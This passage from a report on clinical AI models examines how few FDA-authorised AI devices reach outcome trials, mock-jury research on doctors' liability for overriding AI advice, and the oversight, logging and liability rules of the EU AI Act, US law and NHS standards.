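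A third approach, described by Fosset and colleagues, is a statistical method that gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition, such as those who triggered an alert and went untreated. The weighted records then approximate those of a hospital where treatment did not depend on the patient's changing condition. The method fails if staff treat nearly everyone who triggers an alert, because too few untreated patients remain to learn from. Pausing the alerts can supply more untreated patients, and Fosset and colleagues suggest retraining a suspended model on records from the period when it was off.

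### How few devices reach a trial

Most AI devices on the US market have no public record of reaching this stage. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
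| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 32 had industry sponsors, 25 had no more than 500 participants, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health as their main measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

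The count of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, but they could not open some of the links and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. A broader, earlier analysis reported by MedTech Dive found 148 devices that researchers had tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. On the other hand, Abulibdeh and colleagues classify four of their 34 trials as retrospective. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. For software that measures the size of an organ on a scan, accuracy may be most of what matters.

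They propose a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and a trial of at least 2,000 at several centres afterwards. That would be a real advance for common outcomes, since a trial with 1,000 patients in each group could detect a fall in complications from 30% to about 24%. The same trial would be far too small for deaths on general wards, where about 3% of patients in the Saudi trial died. Detecting a 15% reduction from that level would take about 42,000 patients, even if researchers could randomise them individually.

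## What the law asks of clinicians, hospitals and developers

The risk of a lawsuit can influence whether a clinician overrides a model they suspect is wrong. In the US and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Whether there was a breach depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Courts have decided few cases on how AI changes that standard, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

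### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. The researchers asked more than 1,300 laypeople to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and randomised them to five versions of the facts. One version left AI out, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate. The figures below are for the brain bleed and come from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

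| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist agreed with a wrong AI output in the second row and overrode a correct one in the last row. The patient suffered the same harm in both, but support for the radiologist was about 23 percentage points lower after the override. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. The small difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

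Bettelheim's headline is broader than the finding, because the experiment measured only the legal risk of wrongly overriding the AI. Whenever the AI disagreed with the radiologist in these cases, the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm harms nobody and is unlikely to be sued. The experiment also included no patient injured by an unnecessary biopsy after a radiologist followed a false alarm. Participants judged a hypothetical case, without the weeks of testimony and argument that a real jury may hear.

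Radiologists can't know in advance which of their overrides will turn out to be wrong, so the result could still change how they work. Bernstein is concerned about defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans to protect themselves. Bramley and colleagues estimated a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4.4% for the chest X-ray software in Manchester. That software only reorders a queue, but at that PPV, ordering a CT scan for every flagged X-ray would mean scanning about 22 people without lung cancer for each person with it.

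Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. A hospital that has run a shadow trial has error rates for its own patients, which may be more relevant to a case than the supplier's. Bettelheim also reports that a later study by Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's liability, but doctors may not have time to do this.

### Standard and non-standard care

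Tacconelli and colleagues tested AI treatment advice, which can also cause harm when a doctor follows it. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who got worse after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

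| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

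All three groups gave doctors lower ratings for rejecting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care. Those doctors departed from normal practice as well as from the AI, so the lower ratings can't be attributed to the override alone. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. Among the US public, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points to a doctor's rating whether or not the dose was standard, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed.

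When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. A doctor who overrides a model in order to follow established guidelines therefore seems to run less legal risk than one who overrides it on a personal hunch. This weakens an earlier prediction by legal scholars that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. The US result also matches an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

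Every average in the table is above the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole found even the least popular decision reasonable, but they did not deliver a verdict. The experiment used a single cancer case, and the analysis included only 1,202 of the 2,291 US participants because many did not finish or failed attention checks. The 248 German physicians stood in for the independent experts whom German courts appoint, but they came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of giving evidence.

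### Blame for hospitals and suppliers

Patients can also blame the hospital that chose the model. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that participants held the hospital more responsible for harm involving AI than for harm involving only a human physician, and were more likely to say they would complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker if the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

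That gives hospitals a reason to involve physicians substantively, but a hospital might also reduce blame by just having a physician sign each output, even if the physician rarely catches an error. Participants' stated intentions also may not reliably predict how many injured patients would sue.

The physician may then take the blame instead. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI suppliers, health systems or regulators. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports a warning from Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, that clinicians could become a "liability sink". They risk a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad AI advice.

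Suppliers are harder to hold liable under English law. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, but courts have held that software alone is not a product. A patient would usually have to prove negligence, which is difficult when several companies contributed to a system that nobody can fully explain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, sees an advantage in negligence law because courts can adapt it to the facts of each case. By contrast, the EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

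In US law, a drug manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor, known as a learned intermediary. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that this doctrine works differently when AI advises a clinician than when it advises a patient directly. If courts let software suppliers use the same defence, a supplier could protect itself by warning clinicians to check every output, even if they have no practical way to do so.

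Hospitals' own rules can make the imbalance worse. At a Shenzhen hospital described in *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward*, a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, a panel reviews the case and can divide liability among the clinician, the hospital and the developer. An unsure clinician would be safer agreeing with the AI, because any blame might then be shared. Liability for an override also depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, rather than on what the clinician could have known.

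The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice. It adopted this policy on 9 November 2026, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* (2026). The AMA also wants suppliers to be liable for defective products. Physicians gain no protection from the policy unless legislators act on it.

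### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anybody is harmed. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. The developer and the hospital have separate duties for high-risk AI.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and does not explicitly require an experiment to measure that rate. A warning in the manual might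 therefore satisfy a lenient assessor, although in the trials described earlier, clinicians who had been taught about AI's errors still followed incorrect output.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the developer and the hospital can identify risks and monitor its operation. For medical AI, it doesn't require the log to contain the clinician's first judgement, final action or reason for an override, so a system could comply without producing a useful override log.

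Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, report serious incidents and suspend use if it may present a serious risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law requires a different period.

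Keeping logs for six months is not long enough for some models. The Amsterdam cardiology model predicts events over two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not check most of the predictions.

Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026). The guide cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. According to the guide, hospitals must also assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, but Article 27 of the Act requires this only for uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but does not cover most medical devices.

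### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the August 2026 start date for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many guides, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give the old date.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to improve staff's knowledge of AI began |
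| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where medical device law can replace parts of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in most medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Even in August 2028, the duties will not cover every model in use. A supplier that has already sold one unit of a system can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could discourage a supplier from redesigning a weak model, because a significant change would bring the whole system under the Act. The 2030 deadline limits the exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which could include many public hospitals.

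The amendment may also reduce developers' duties. The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15, including those on logs and human oversight, for products whose sector law already gives equal or better protection. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals could still have to provide competent overseers even if developers follow device law instead of Article 14.

The duty to train staff already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Hospitals and developers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment also allows but does not require hospitals to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for biased errors. They may do this if it is strictly necessary, no other data would do and they apply strict safeguards.

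### Decision support in US law

In the United States, the first legal issue is whether software counts as a medical device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
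4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that marks mammograms fails the first condition even if it shows the reasons for its output. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the recommendation could meet all four conditions.

In its 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA warns of automation bias, meaning that people may rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially when they must act too quickly to consider other information. An alarm for a patient who may deteriorate within hours is therefore difficult to fit within the exemption. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives only one recommendation. The conditions in the statute bind developers, while the guidance explains how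 the FDA interprets them.

The fourth condition requires only that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they do so or find it helpful. Software that is open to review can still mislead a careful reader. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis when a cited source seemed to support the system's wrong one.

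Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health record systems to give users details of the predictive models they supply, such as the training data and how the models were validated. In December 2025, the government proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals would be unwise to depend on them alone. A separate rule under the Affordable Care Act, in force since May 2025, requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This rule might not cover the cost-based score that underestimated Black patients' needs, because that score didn't use race as an input.

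State laws tend to add duties for clinicians rather than protect them when they override AI. For example, a 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it produces and tell patients about its use. The duty to review implies that practitioners can disagree with the AI, but it does not protect them from a lawsuit if they are wrong.

### Whether a hospital has to run a shadow trial

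None of the main rules or guidelines in the table makes a local shadow trial compulsory for every clinical prediction model.

| Rule or guidance | Binding on hospitals? | What it expects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from August 2028 for most devices | Human oversight and monitoring during use |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Yes, if they receive federal funds | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
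| DCB0160 (English NHS) | Yes | A clinical safety case before use |
| Joint Commission guidance (US) | No | Monitoring, staff training and checks for risk and bias |

DCB0160 comes closest. It requires an NHS organisation to identify the hazards of a new IT system, decide how to control them and set out the evidence in a safety case, under the supervision of a qualified clinician. The hospital can choose what evidence to use. The Greater Manchester trusts used their silent run of the chest X-ray software to prepare their safety case, and Bramley and colleagues describe the silent phase as consistent with guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists. Another trust could try to rely on the supplier's data and published studies instead, but its case would be weak for a fault like the one in Toronto, which came from the hospital's own image files.

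The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation merely by ignoring it. However, a patient's lawyer may still use it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

The July 2026 amendment also lets developers of AI medical devices test them in real-world conditions under the Act before sale, subject to safeguards and to device law. The amendment makes such testing easier to arrange but does not require a hospital that later buys the device to repeat it.

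### A right to override without time or information

Clinicians in the experiments described earlier were already free to reject the model's output, but many followed it when it was wrong. A formal right to override it would have changed little, because they had not recognised the errors.

The right is more useful to a clinician who has recognised an error but fears the consequences of acting. A nurse whose employer disciplines staff for departing from protocol needs to know that a reasonable override will not lead to punishment. The Shenzhen hospital's rule gives its clinicians the final decision but holds them responsible if they are wrong, which could deter them from using that power when they are unsure.

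Clinicians also need time to check alerts. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the 140 patients flagged for sepsis in every 1,000 admissions at Tufts would need about 23 hours of staff time. A team with less time has the legal authority to override every alert, but it would have to decide on some of them without a proper check.

Clinicians also need information that may not be in an individual patient's record. A hospital may know from pooled records that a model often fails for one group of patients. If it does not tell its doctors, they have the authority to override the model's output but no reason to doubt it.

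Article 26's requirement to give overseers the "necessary support" could cover both needs, but the Act sets no staffing level or minimum time for a check. A hospital could test whether its overseers have enough time by comparing shifts, as suggested earlier for missed alerts. If clinicians catch half of the wrong outputs on quiet shifts and a tenth on busy ones, a new policy on the right to override is unlikely to help, and the hospital would need to add staff or reduce alerts.
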